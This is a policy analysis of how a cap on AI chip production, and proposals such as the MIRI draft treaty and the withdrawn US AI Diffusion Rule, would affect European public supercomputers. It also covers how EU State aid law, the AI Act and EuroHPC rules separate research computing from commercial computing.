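The whole-machine figures assume that every chip works on one model without interruption. On JUPITER, the centre would have to stop everyone else's work for weeks to allow this. Large runs also break down. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, most of them due to hardware. Meta had engineers and software ready to restart the run quickly, but a start-up new to supercomputers probably wouldn't.

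Experiments also take computing time. Before the final run, developers train many smaller models to choose a design and a mix of data, and some of those attempts fail. A team that used half its allocation on experiments would have half the FLOP shown in the tables left to train the final model.

Computing time can't replace missing data either. The 15 trillion tokens Meta used would be very hard to match in Latvian or Maltese, which is one reason for projects such as MultiSynt's dataset.

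A growing share of AI computing also goes into reinforcement learning. The developer has a trained model attempt many problems, scores the answers and adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts. Separate groups of chips can do this without the very fast connections that ordinary training needs, so a machine the size of HammerHAI could be more useful for improving an existing open model than one would expect from its training figures. But chips generating text spend much of their time fetching data from memory, so assuming 40% utilisation would usually be too optimistic.

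Inference also takes computing time, and EuroHPC is preparing for more of it. IT4LIA and HammerHAI will each have a separate section with inference chips from the Dutch company Axelera AI, and half of the public time in the first Lot 1 gigafactory contracts is for ready-made AI services. Accelerators can't be used for training while they are running models for users, so a gigafactory that rented out most of its capacity for inference might not train any large models.

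## How would a cap on chip production reach European public computers?

A production cap would affect Europe's public computers mainly by reducing the supply of new accelerators. EuroHPC buys nearly all of its accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, which also supply private AI laboratories, and no plant in the EU could make replacements. Under a cap, EuroHPC would have to outbid other buyers or rely on someone to reserve a share for it. No cap exists, and the closest proposals contain few provisions to reserve chips for research.

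A cap would not affect existing machines such as JUPITER at first, because it would limit only new production. The shortage would begin when a centre needed to replace or expand its machine, which could be soon. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, told Science|Business in *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) that an AI factory built at that time would be outdated within three years.

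A cap on accelerators would affect some scientists less than others, because it would not apply to ordinary processors, and about two-thirds of EuroHPC's nodes have no accelerators. But research groups whose software depends on accelerators would have few alternatives.

### Who gets the chips when there are fewer of them?

A cap on chip production sets only the total number of chips made. If governments agreed that the world's plants could make half as many accelerators as buyers wanted, someone would still have to decide which buyers went without.

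If governments let the market allocate the scarce chips, prices would rise until enough buyers gave up. An AI company could raise its bid if it expected to earn more from each chip, which a climate research group couldn't do. EuroHPC would be in a weak position because the EU and the participating states fix its budgets years ahead. Italy's new AI machine costs about €36,000 per accelerator, including storage and installation. If a shortage raised that to €54,000, the same €290 million would buy about 5,400 accelerators instead of 8,000.

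The public share of the gigafactories would shrink in a similar way. If scarcity raised the price from €2 to €3 per GPU-hour before consortia bid, the fixed public budget would buy 6% of a medium-sized gigafactory's first phase instead of 9%. The tender's limit on second-phase prices would protect public users from later price rises, but a consortium might not expand if chips became much more expensive.

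Governments could instead let each owner replace its old chips, which would favour whoever had the most chips when the cap began. EuroHPC has about 72,000 H100-equivalents installed or on order, not counting the Finnish and French machines, whose size is uncertain. If owners could replace a fifth of their stock each year, EuroHPC would get about 14,400 a year, enough for another JUPITER every 20 months. Colossus 2, xAI's data centre, would get about 320,000 a year if it has the 1.6 million estimated earlier.

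The gigafactories would do worst under this rule because they have no old chips to replace. The seven planned facilities need at least 220,000 H100-equivalents for their first phase and 600,000 at full size. If a cap began before they opened, they would need an allowance for new facilities.

Quotas by country or permits by type of use would avoid some of these problems, but both need an authority with the power to refuse a buyer. Under a country quota, each country would also still have to decide who gets its share. Germany, for example, would have to divide its chips among JUPITER, its universities, its carmakers and any gigafactory on its territory.

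### How much does Europe depend on American suppliers?

The Council of the European Union acknowledged in 2026 that the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips. Stan noted when the tender opened that the gigafactories, which EuroHPC JU calls "sovereign" infrastructure, will still use American chips.

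The American companies Nvidia and AMD design their most advanced chips but have them made mainly by TSMC in Taiwan, which has around 90% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced logic chips. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that accelerators need. A production cap would work by controlling these companies' few plants, so EuroHPC couldn't avoid the cap by switching from Nvidia to AMD.

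The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, meant to give gigafactory consortia "seamless access to necessary hardware", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). The letters follow up on the EU–US trade deal. In the August 2025 joint statement on that deal, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Consortia can buy from any supplier in Europe or "likeminded countries" and may set aside part of their spending for European start-ups.

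BTW Media pointed out that the letters are neither chip orders nor delivery guarantees. They would therefore be of little use under a cap. Even a firm order might not be enough, because supply contracts commonly excuse sellers when a government blocks delivery. The letters also concern the gigafactory consortia, not the supercomputers that EuroHPC buys for itself.

France has a separate letter of intent with AMD, which AMD (2026) announced in April. It covers access to AMD's computing resources, training for French researchers and start-ups, and work to make good use of the Alice Recoque supercomputer. The agreement could help French scientists get more out of the chips they receive, but AMD doesn't describe it as reserving chips for France.

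The same suppliers have much larger private customers. AMD has agreed to supply Meta with enough accelerators to use 6 gigawatts of power, more than six times the minimum power of all seven gigafactories at full size. Deliveries for the first gigawatt are due to begin in the second half of 2026. The first chips will be a custom version of the MI450, from the same family as the MI430X chips that EuroHPC has ordered for LUMI-AI. If AMD had to choose between Meta and EuroHPC, it would have a strong commercial reason to put Meta first.

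Qualcomm (2026) markets its newest data-centre accelerator, the AI300, for inference, so consortia that wanted to train large models would probably still need Nvidia or AMD. Qualcomm is also seeking sales to the biggest private buyers. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that Qualcomm was paying Amazon in equity to become a customer, and that Meta would use Qualcomm's new data-centre processor from 2028.

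### Could European processors fill the gap?

European-designed chips could not soon make up for a shortage of accelerators. The best-known European project is SiPearl, a French company that grew out of the European Processor Initiative, an EU-funded effort to design a processor for supercomputers. Its first chip, Rhea1, is a general-purpose processor. It can run scientific software and work alongside accelerators, but it can't replace them for training large models.

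Philippe Notton, SiPearl's chief executive, told Science|Business that a European GPU would need far more investment. He also saw software as an obstacle. Many researchers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, and he expected them to keep using Nvidia's chips as long as they used CUDA. Moving to another company's chips can mean rewriting and retesting years of work.

Designing chips in Europe wouldn't remove the dependence on foreign plants either, since TSMC also makes Rhea1. A European accelerator would count towards the cap depending on what it could do and where it was made, regardless of who designed it. To escape the shortage altogether, Europe would need its own leading-edge plant as well as its own designs, and the cap would cover that plant too if Europe joined.

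### What happened when the United States planned to ration chips?

The nearest precedent is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which the Biden administration announced on 13 January 2025. It would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy from American companies. Because it was an export control, Nvidia could still have made as many chips as it liked and sold elsewhere any it couldn't send to Poland. A production cap would leave fewer chips for everyone. But in both cases a government decides which buyers get fewer chips than they want, so Europe's reaction to the rule is informative.

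The rule split the EU in two:

| Treatment | EU member states |
|---|---|
| No limit | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden |
| Limited | The other 17, including Austria, Czechia, Greece, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal and Romania |

This division was a problem for EuroHPC, because five of its nine machines at the time were in restricted countries and it was planning three more in such countries. Ten of the 19 AI factories it has since chosen are in countries from the restricted group, and ten of the 18 states that have signed up to buy time at the gigafactories are also from that group.

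A restriction on Luxembourg would also have affected users in Germany, because the US government counted chips by the country where they would be installed, while EuroHPC allocates their computing time across borders.

The quotas would have restricted AI factories much less than gigafactories. The White House put the basic limit at about 50,000 advanced GPUs per restricted country, to last until 2027. MeluXina-AI, the new machine in Luxembourg, is equal to about 2,500 H100s, or 5% of such a quota. Even a medium-sized gigafactory needs 75,000 H100-equivalents, more than a whole country's quota. A company could have asked for more by applying for "validated end-user" status, which required it to comply with US regulations, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU protests new US AI chip restrictions*.

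The rule also exempted smaller orders, "such as those placed by universities, medical institutions, and research organisations", the Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* reported. The exemption depended on the size of the order, which the White House set at up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs, so a start-up could have used it as easily as a university. MeluXina-AI would have exceeded that limit, and Luxembourg would have needed an American export licence for the machine even if only scientists had used it.

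The Commission objected on the day of the announcement. In a joint statement, Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners responsible for technology and trade, argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They asked for unlimited purchases and looked ahead to talks with the incoming Trump administration. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, addressed supercomputers more specifically, telling Science|Business that the rule might affect current and future computing capacity in several member states and that the Commission would consult governments and industry. EuroHPC doesn't appear to have made its own public statement.

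Others objected to the division of the EU rather than the rationing. In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the three ministers warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Hoos couldn't think of a reason to exempt Germany but not Luxembourg. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents the technology industry, was still objecting in May to the "tiered and inconsistent approach". None of these objections included a request for special treatment for science.

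The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of it was due to apply. European buyers therefore never had to work within the quotas, and the exemption for small orders was never tested. The EU's protests may have contributed to the withdrawal, but Nvidia had also campaigned against the rule, and the new administration had its own reasons for dropping it.

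### What would the most detailed proposal do to a European supercomputer?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft agreement that includes a limit on chip production. It is written as a treaty with commentary and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist, and they describe its numbers as guesses that need more study.

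The production limit is only a small part of the draft. Article VI would put chip plants under international monitoring, and plants that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An Executive Council could also limit total annual production to stop any country from stockpiling chips that it could use to develop superintelligence quickly after leaving the agreement. The limit should still allow "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications".

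The article gives no figure for the limit, no method for dividing the chips, and no definition of "approved applications". Climate simulation would be an obvious candidate, but the article includes no guarantee for it. Sales between member countries would have a presumption of approval, which would help EuroHPC place an order but wouldn't ensure that any chips were left to buy.

The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. It could admit others or invite them to take part in discussions, but every member would have to agree before it acted. So unless it admitted the EU or a European state, Europe would have no vote on the size of the cap. A European country that stayed out of the agreement would be worse off, because AI chip sales to it would face a presumption of denial. If even one EU member state refused to join, EuroHPC could again install new chips at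 some sites but not others.

The draft's registration requirement would affect existing supercomputers much sooner than the production limit would. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility open to inspection. The definition includes "every supercomputer" as an example. JUPITER is about 1,500 times the threshold, and Sweden's Mimer, the smallest of the new AI machines, is more than 60 times the threshold.

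Many university departments would be over the threshold too. Scher and colleagues also give the example of three servers with eight H100s each in the same building. A research group might have to move these to a larger centre and use them remotely, though it would still own them. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too much to ask, since many people already rent computers through the cloud. It could bring more chips into centres like those EuroHPC uses, but these centres would also have to deal with the inspectors.

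Inspectors would monitor the machines continuously, using methods such as cameras, power measurements and rerunning declared work. If the inspectors couldn't tell whether a machine was doing something prohibited, its operator would have to switch it off. This could be awkward for EuroHPC, whose machines run jobs for hundreds of projects, many with their own software.

### Would scientists still be able to train AI models?

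Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval, with the training code and data open to examination. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present and consent in writing.

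These thresholds would rule out the largest projects on EuroHPC's machines. The table assumes that each project uses all its computing time for one training run at 40% utilisation.

| Computing time | Training FLOP | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fast Lane grant on H100s | 7×10^22 | Needs approval |
| Commission's translation department, further training of Mixtral | 9×10^22 | Needs approval, just under the limit for existing models |
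| Each Large AI Grand Challenge winner, if split equally | 1×10^24 | At the limit for new models |
| Most that one company could use on MareNostrum 5 in a year | 6×10^24 | Prohibited |
| EUROPA consortium, at most | 1.3×10^25 | Prohibited, 13 times over the limit |

A project that trained several smaller models could stay within the rules. Conventional simulations of any size would face no limit, because the rules define a "training run" as a process that adjusts an AI model's parameters. AI models for science would often be small enough too. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a weather model, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's chips. This took roughly 10^22 FLOP, around the level at which a developer would need approval.

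Article VIII of the draft, on restricted research, permits and encourages AI research for specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. Article IV would also let officials authorise training runs above the normal limit for activities such as medical technology. These provisions cover research and training. A materials scientist could use them to defend a project, but they would not give her any chips, because the production limit is in a different article with no matching exception.

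Article VII comes closest to treating non-AI computing differently. It would let inspectors vary their methods according to how likely a machine was to be used for AI. A centre that ran only simulations might therefore get lighter inspections, but it would still have to register and would need replacement chips from the same limited supply.

Article VIII of the agreement would also restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. That could stop a European company from developing an accelerator to compete with Nvidia's, even one intended for research. Europe could therefore remain dependent on existing suppliers for as long as the restriction lasted.

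### Do other proposals protect research?

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting the amount of computation used to train and run AI rather than the number of chips made. The United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip plants would negotiate an agreement and create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would agree limits with member countries, which would write them into law, and it could lower the limits as algorithms improved. Hardware would report its use directly to the agency, and export controls would keep high-end chips from countries that stayed out.

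A limit on AI computation would, in principle, restrict scientific computing less than a cap on chip production. A climate model that isn't AI wouldn't count towards the limit, and EuroHPC could buy as many chips as it could afford. But the agency would need some way to tell that a chip was running a climate model. Aguirre's steps for international oversight don't exempt research, and an exemption for non-AI work may have seemed unnecessary because the scheme counts only AI.

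The table puts these two proposals next to the withdrawn American rule. None of them is in force.

| Measure | What it limits | Threshold | Treatment of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Article IV | Training runs | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for existing models; approval above 10^22 | Officials may make exceptions for particular purposes |
| MIRI draft, Article V | Unmonitored chip clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | No exemption; supercomputers explicitly included |
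| MIRI draft, Article VI | Annual production of AI chips | Optional, with no figure | No exemption; possible growth for undefined "approved applications" |
| *Keep the Future Human*, international steps | Computation used for AI | Agreed by an international agency, which can lower it | No research exemption |
| AI Diffusion Rule, withdrawn in 2025 | Exports of AI chips to most countries | About 50,000 GPUs per restricted country | Small orders exempt, whoever placed them |

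None of these provisions exempts a computer because a university or public body owns it. Exemptions under the American rule depended on size, and purpose matters in the MIRI draft only in the rules on research and training. The draft's rules on production, where EuroHPC would need protection most, do not mention science. The omission may not be deliberate. Scher and colleagues wanted to prevent secret AI projects, which could use a research institute's supercomputer as easily as a company's. They also expected enough production to continue to allow replacements, in which case scientists might not run short.

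Their commentary includes the harsher option of banning AI chip production altogether if monitoring proved impossible. They prefer to let production continue because of the chips' potential benefits. Under a complete ban, EuroHPC could keep its machines running only with spare parts, and a scientific exemption would be useless unless at least one plant stayed open to supply it.

### Could the EU reserve chips for its own computers?

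The EU is working on its own rationing tool, but it would probably be of little use to EuroHPC. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) to replace the 2023 semiconductor law. Euronews (2026) reported from a draft that the Commission would be able to organise joint purchasing during a supply crisis and request priority orders, which put one customer ahead of others in a manufacturer's queue.

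The EU has the most power over plants on its own territory, but none of them makes leading-edge accelerators. The plant that TSMC and three partners are building in Dresden is designed for older types of chip, mainly for cars and industry. The Commission could ask TSMC to give European supercomputers priority at its plants in Taiwan, but it couldn't require it to. Joint purchasing could be more useful, since a supplier would find one large European order harder to ignore than a dozen small ones.

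It is also uncertain whether a production cap would count as a supply crisis. The EU's crisis powers are meant for shortages it wants to end. If European governments had agreed to a cap, they would have deliberately accepted the shortage, and using emergency powers to get more chips could look like evading their own agreement.

Closer ties with Washington might help more. EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reported that in June the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration, part of an American initiative on chip and AI supply chains. If the United States had a large say in dividing capped production, being a recognised partner could improve Europe's chances of getting chips. But the United States had already recognised ten EU states as close allies under the Diffusion Rule, and that didn't protect the other 17.

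Europe's strongest bargaining tool is ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Hoos mentioned it in January 2025 as a possible lever against American restrictions, but warned that using it could badly damage the company. In negotiations over a cap, the EU could ask for a guaranteed share of chips for research in return for helping to control ASML's exports. It would have to do this before signing anything like the MIRI draft, because Article VI would require the whole Executive Council to consent to sales of chipmaking equipment. The United States and China could then each block ASML's sales, and the Netherlands would have no vote unless the Council admitted it.

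## How does European law already separate research from commercial computing?

European law has no single test for scientific computing. Three sets of rules separate research from commerce, and they can classify the same work differently. If a start-up uses free EuroHPC time to train a model it plans to sell, State aid law probably treats the computing as commercial. The AI Act treats it as research and development until the model goes on sale, and the EuroHPC regulation treats it as "innovation". All three are in force, but lawmakers did not write any of them with chip rationing in mind.

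### How much commercial use can a research facility have?

State aid is an advantage that a government gives to particular businesses with public money and that can distort competition within the EU. It is prohibited in principle, but the European Commission can allow it for useful purposes, as it set out in its *Framework for State aid for research and development and innovation* (2021), a draft of the current research rules.

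The JRC, the Commission's research centre, pointed out that when a research body shares its infrastructure with industry, the body, the company or both may be receiving state aid. In the case of a public supercomputer, the research body may be using a subsidised machine to compete with cloud companies, and the company may be getting computing time for less than the market price.

The European Commission's final State aid framework, adopted in October 2022 and published in German as *Unionsrahmen für staatliche Beihilfen zur Förderung von Forschung, Entwicklung und Innovation* (2022), distinguishes between a facility's economic and "non-economic" activities. Governments can fund non-economic activities, such as teaching, independent research and sharing results widely, without giving State aid. Renting equipment to companies and doing contract research for them are economic activities.

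A facility that does both can stay entirely outside the State aid rules if its economic use is "purely ancillary", meaning a minor by-product of its research role. The Commission accepts that this is so if two conditions hold:

- The economic work uses exactly the same inputs as the research, such as equipment and staff.
- It takes up no more than 20% of the facility's overall capacity each year.

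The government funding the facility applies the test first. Danish guidance, ufsn.dk's *State Aid Rules*, tells public funders to follow the framework when they pay for research infrastructure. The Commission can then check the government's assessment, for instance after a competitor complains. In Norway, which is helping to pay for LUMI-AI, the EFTA Surveillance Authority handles these checks under its own version of the framework, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2023).

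### What would 20% of JUPITER be?

The framework doesn't prescribe a unit for measuring capacity, but GPU-hours are the obvious choice for a supercomputer. JUPITER's roughly 24,000 accelerators could supply about 210 million GPU-hours a year, so companies could use up to 42 million. The table compares this limit with EuroHPC's own ceilings on company use, assuming that those ceilings apply to each machine and that paid use comes on top of the industrial AI track.

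| Use of JUPITER | GPU-hours a year | Share of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ancillary economic use under State aid law, at most | 42 million | 20% |
| Industrial AI track, at most | 32 million | 15% |
| Paid commercial use of Union time, at most | 21 million | 10% |
| Industrial AI track and paid use together, at most | 53 million | 25% |

EuroHPC could therefore follow its own rules and still take JUPITER over the State aid limit, even if companies got none of the states' half. If the industrial track were fully used, about 10 million hours would be left for all other commercial use.

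This calculation counts free hours for small firms as economic use, and the Council seems to have seen them the same way. In the preamble to the 2021 regulation, it required payment for "economic activities other than private innovation activities of SMEs", which implies that SMEs' innovation is also an economic activity. But a company's hours don't always count as economic use. If a company and a university share the work, risks and results of a project, the framework can treat the university's part as research.

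The 20% limit also depends on how total capacity is measured. If maintenance and faults left JUPITER available for only 85% of the year, 20% of its usable capacity would be 36 million GPU-hours. The limit applies to the "relevant entity", which might be the supercomputer, the computing centre or the whole Jülich research centre. Commission guidance on the earlier rules, which had the same limit, suggests that part of an organisation can count as an entity if it could do the work on its own. Choosing a larger entity makes the companies' share look smaller, but combining a supercomputer with a chemistry laboratory would require a measure other than GPU-hours, such as costs or staff time.

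A shared queue easily meets the condition about inputs, because companies and scientists use the same chips. A separate section reserved for paying customers might not meet it, however small. The Italian and Stuttgart AI factories are each getting a section of inference chips, and these would be more likely to meet the condition if researchers used them too.

### What happens above 20%?

A facility that exceeds the limit can keep serving companies, and its research doesn't become commercial. But it loses the exemption for ancillary use, so the public money behind all of its economic use can be State aid, including the first 20%.

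Suppose a machine cost €400 million, national governments paid half, and companies use 25% of its capacity. The commercial share of the purchase price is €100 million, of which €50 million is national money that could be State aid. If companies used 20% of the capacity, none of the national money could be State aid. The facility would also need separate accounts for its economic and non-economic work.

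The European Commission's *General Block Exemption Regulation* (2023) lets governments give some aid without asking the Commission first. For research infrastructure, the limit is €35 million per facility. Aid can normally cover up to half of the investment costs linked to economic use, or 60% if at least two member states fund the facility or an EU-level body selected it. The facility must be open to several users on transparent terms and charge them market prices. These rules apply until the end of 2026, and the Commission has been preparing replacements.

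The €50 million in the example is over the limit, so the governments would have to notify the Commission and wait for approval. If they paid before approval, the Commission could order the facility to repay the aid with interest.

### How can companies get free time, then?

The Commission doesn't appear to have issued a decision specifically approving free computing time for companies at AI factories, most likely because the Union's share of the time is not State aid to the companies. State aid comes from member states, whereas the EU pays for Union access time and EuroHPC, an EU body, chooses who gets it.

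The Council still wanted EU funding to be "consistent with State aid principles", partly to avoid driving out private investment. It justified free computing time for SMEs by saying that their innovation faces "particular market failures". For example, a small firm may struggle to finance a risky project even if the project would benefit others too.

A government that gives companies free time on its own share of a machine can't use this explanation. It could instead use the EU's general allowance for small amounts of aid, which is €300,000 per company over three years. At the €2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that is 150,000 GPU-hours, or three full Fast Lane allocations. The block exemption also allows free "innovation support services" for SMEs, worth up to €220,000 over three years. Either would be enough for fine-tuning, but not for the millions of hours that the largest company projects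 use.

A government could instead convert some of its share into Union access time. This might help under State aid rules because EuroHPC would then choose the companies, but that isn't certain, since national money still paid for the hours.

### Why is the gigafactory tender built around purchases?

A gigafactory couldn't qualify as a research facility with a little commercial use, because most of its customers will be commercial. The public authorities are instead buying a service from it. If they pay a normal market price after an open competition, the payment doesn't subsidise the consortium.

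Under section 4 of EuroHPC JU's tender specifications, if states commit more than the EU does to a gigafactory, they normally reduce their contributions until the two match. They can choose to pay more in return for extra computing time, but the amount above the EU's contribution must follow State aid rules. For example, the EU pays up to €100 million for the first phase of a medium-sized gigafactory. If the host state wanted to spend €150 million, it would need a State aid basis for the last €50 million.

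The tender doesn't explain why the matched part is treated differently. Before the tender opened, EuroHPC JU told governments that they would have no role in evaluating bids, partly to support the "non-imputability of the State". Aid counts as State aid only if the decision to give it can be attributed to a government. EuroHPC warned that a state which limited its commitment to single-country projects would have some control over who won, which would weaken the argument that the decision was not the state's. It also told governments not to discuss future bids with particular consortia.

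This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Governments supply half of the public money, and each commits it to a site on its own territory. If governments also invest in a consortium, as the Spanish and Catalan governments reportedly plan to, they will need to show that a private investor would have accepted the same terms.

Section 4 also covers subsidies from outside the EU. Bidders must notify EuroHPC of financial contributions of €4 million or more from any non-EU country over the previous three years. State aid law doesn't cover subsidies from foreign governments such as the US or the UAE, so the EU has a separate regulation for them.

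### When does an AI model stop being research?

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. One covers models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development on any model or system before it goes on the market or into service.

The start-up in Ljubljana that wants to sell a model for reading engineering drawings can't claim that scientific research is its sole purpose. But the pre-market exemption covers its training and laboratory tests, though not tests in real-world conditions. The exemption ends when the company first supplies the model in the EU as part of its business, even if it charges nothing.

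The AI Act is clearer than the EuroHPC regulation about how to treat a three-month pilot with one paying customer. EuroHPC might still count the pilot as innovation. Under the AI Act, the customer would normally be using the system for its intended purpose, so the research exemption would no longer apply.

Once the model is on sale, the company has the same duties as a competitor that rented accelerators from Amazon, even though the public paid for its computing. Neither the AI Act nor the EuroHPC regulation requires the company to pay for the computing time afterwards.

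Duties under the AI Act depend on the kind of model and, for general-purpose models, largely on the size of the training run. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treated a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it could generate language, images or video. A full Fast Lane grant provides about 7×10^22 FLOP, just below that threshold. Each winner of the Large AI Grand Challenge had enough computing time for about 10^24 FLOP. A company that sells a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on these duties only if it makes a substantial change, which the guidelines put at a third of the original training computation.

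The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so this duty can begin during training, before the model is on the market. It could apply to the EUROPA consortium if the consortium used its maximum award, about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, for a single model.

The developer is the first to decide whether an exemption applies. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

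University models can be difficult to classify. A weather model that only researchers use fits the exemption for scientific research well, but a language model released for anyone to use for any purpose fits it much less well, even if the university is not acting commercially. A company that builds the released model into a product has its own duties for that product.

### What are "innovation activities"?

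The EuroHPC regulation does not define the term, which in effect means commercially motivated development work that the Council decided to subsidise. EuroHPC decides whether a project qualifies when a company applies.

The words "where appropriate" in the 2021 rule on free computing time give EuroHPC some discretion. The Council of the European Union left those words out of the equivalent 2026 rule for gigafactories, so EuroHPC may have less discretion to charge eligible firms for using gigafactories.

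State aid law defines a similar category, "experimental development", much more fully. It means using existing knowledge to create new or improved products, including through prototypes and pilots. It can include a prototype that is also the final commercial product, if building it only for a demonstration would be too expensive. That fits a trained AI model well, because a developer that has used months of computing time on a model will usually sell the same weights it tested. The definition excludes routine or periodic changes to existing products. Training the first version of a chatbot would therefore count as innovation, but refreshing it every month with new data probably wouldn't.

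EuroHPC could borrow this definition, but its subsidy is more generous than the usual one. Under the block exemption, a small company can normally receive aid for 45% of the cost of experimental development, or 60% if, for example, it shares the results widely. EuroHPC covers the full cost of computing. One Fast Lane allocation, worth €100,000, would be a tenth of the cost of a €1 million project, but computing could be most of the cost of a large language model.

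### What does each test miss?

| Test | What it measures | Who applies it | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State aid, ancillary use | Share of a facility's annual capacity | Funding government, then the Commission | Funding for economic use can become State aid |
| AI Act, research exemptions | Purpose of a model and whether it is on the market | Developer, then the AI Office or national authorities | The Act's duties apply, with possible fines |
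| EuroHPC, private innovation | Mainly the size of the company | EuroHPC | The company pays or gets no time |

The capacity test applies the same 20% limit however much computing that share represents. On JUPITER, it represents 42 million GPU-hours, or about 6×10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A company could train a model that the AI Act presumes to pose systemic risk, and State aid law could still class the work as ancillary. The test also does not limit what universities do with the rest of the machine. They could train an even larger model and publish it, and the computing would count as non-economic.

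The AI Act has the opposite gap. A company can use any number of chips to develop a model before releasing it, and may never need to release it. According to the Act's preamble, a general-purpose model that a company uses only for internal processes can stay outside the rules if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

Company size is easy to check but can be misleading. To count as an SME, a firm must have fewer than 250 staff but needs to meet only one of the EU's two financial limits. An AI start-up with €1 billion in the bank and almost no sales can therefore qualify, provided a larger company doesn't control it, while a mature engineering firm with 300 employees and far less money can't.

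The authorities also collect different information. EuroHPC's governing board must monitor Union access time by type of user, and each gigafactory's operator will have to send it an audit report and usage data by 31 January every year. The AI Office can ask the developer of a general-purpose model how much computation went into training. Comparing these records could show which commercial models were trained using free time on public supercomputers, but the EuroHPC regulation doesn't require anyone to do this.

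## Which exemption for scientific computing would survive these arrangements?

No simple exemption would survive these arrangements intact. If a production cap exempted publicly owned computers, it would also exempt the AI factories where companies train commercial models. An exemption based on the type of chip would also cover private laboratories with the same chips. Tests based on the user, the purpose or the size of each training run would result in fewer mistakes, but inspectors would have to keep checking the machines for years. Governments would probably do better to reserve a fixed number of chips for science within the cap.

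Neither the cap nor any of these exemptions exists, so we can only infer from today's contracts and access rules how each would apply to a European supercomputer.

All of these exemptions have a timing problem. A production cap counts an accelerator when it leaves the plant, but whether a computer is scientific depends on what people do with it over the next five years or so. Officials could check the owner and the type of chip at the time of sale, but they would learn about users, purposes and training runs only after the chips were running.

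Three machines make useful test cases. Arrhenius in Sweden is a general research machine of about 1,500 H100-equivalents. IT4LIA in Bologna is an AI factory whose new machine will have about 20,000. The third is a medium-sized gigafactory, which would have at least 75,000 at full size. If the aim is to slow commercial AI without slowing science, a good exemption would cover nearly all of Arrhenius, some of IT4LIA and very little of the gigafactory.

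### Should it depend on who owns the computer?

An ownership test is the easiest to apply. Chip plants' sales to public bodies would not count toward the cap, and an official could check a sale with little more than the contract and a list of serial numbers.

Arrhenius and IT4LIA would both be fully exempt, which is about right for Arrhenius. But at IT4LIA, companies could get up to a quarter of the computing time through EuroHPC's access routes alone, and the exemption would cover the chips they used.

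The gigafactory would get no exemption because the consortium owns its chips, even though university groups will be among its users. If the EU bought part of the equipment outright, as the law allows, those chips would belong to EuroHPC and be exempt, although the same people might use them for the same work.

Governments could also widen the exemption without building anything. In 2026 the Council of the European Union created a "EuroHPC AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal" for national public computers that EuroHPC hasn't helped to fund. The seal is meant to connect these computers to EuroHPC's network. But if every computer with the EuroHPC name were exempt, any member state with a publicly owned AI data centre would have a reason to apply for the seal.

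The obvious fix is to exempt only the share of a machine that researchers use. If companies had 25% of the time, 25% of the chips would count towards the cap. This would remove the worst error, but officials would need records of who used the machine, and the test would no longer be simple.

### Could the type of chip decide it?

Simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic and AI training doesn't. But if governments exempted chips that are fast at 64-bit work, they would also exempt many of the best AI chips, including the H100, which are fast at both. Lux, a new American supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, uses AMD's MI355X. OLCF, the facility that runs Lux, says the chip can do 78 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 5,000 trillion of the 8-bit operations used in AI training.

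If the exemption required chips to perform at least 30 trillion 64-bit operations per second, those in Arrhenius and IT4LIA would pass, but so would every H100 in a private AI laboratory. Nvidia's GB300 would fail because it is far slower at 64-bit work. A gigafactory's status would therefore depend on which chips its consortium bought, and the test would distinguish two generations of Nvidia's AI chips more reliably than it distinguished scientific from commercial computing.

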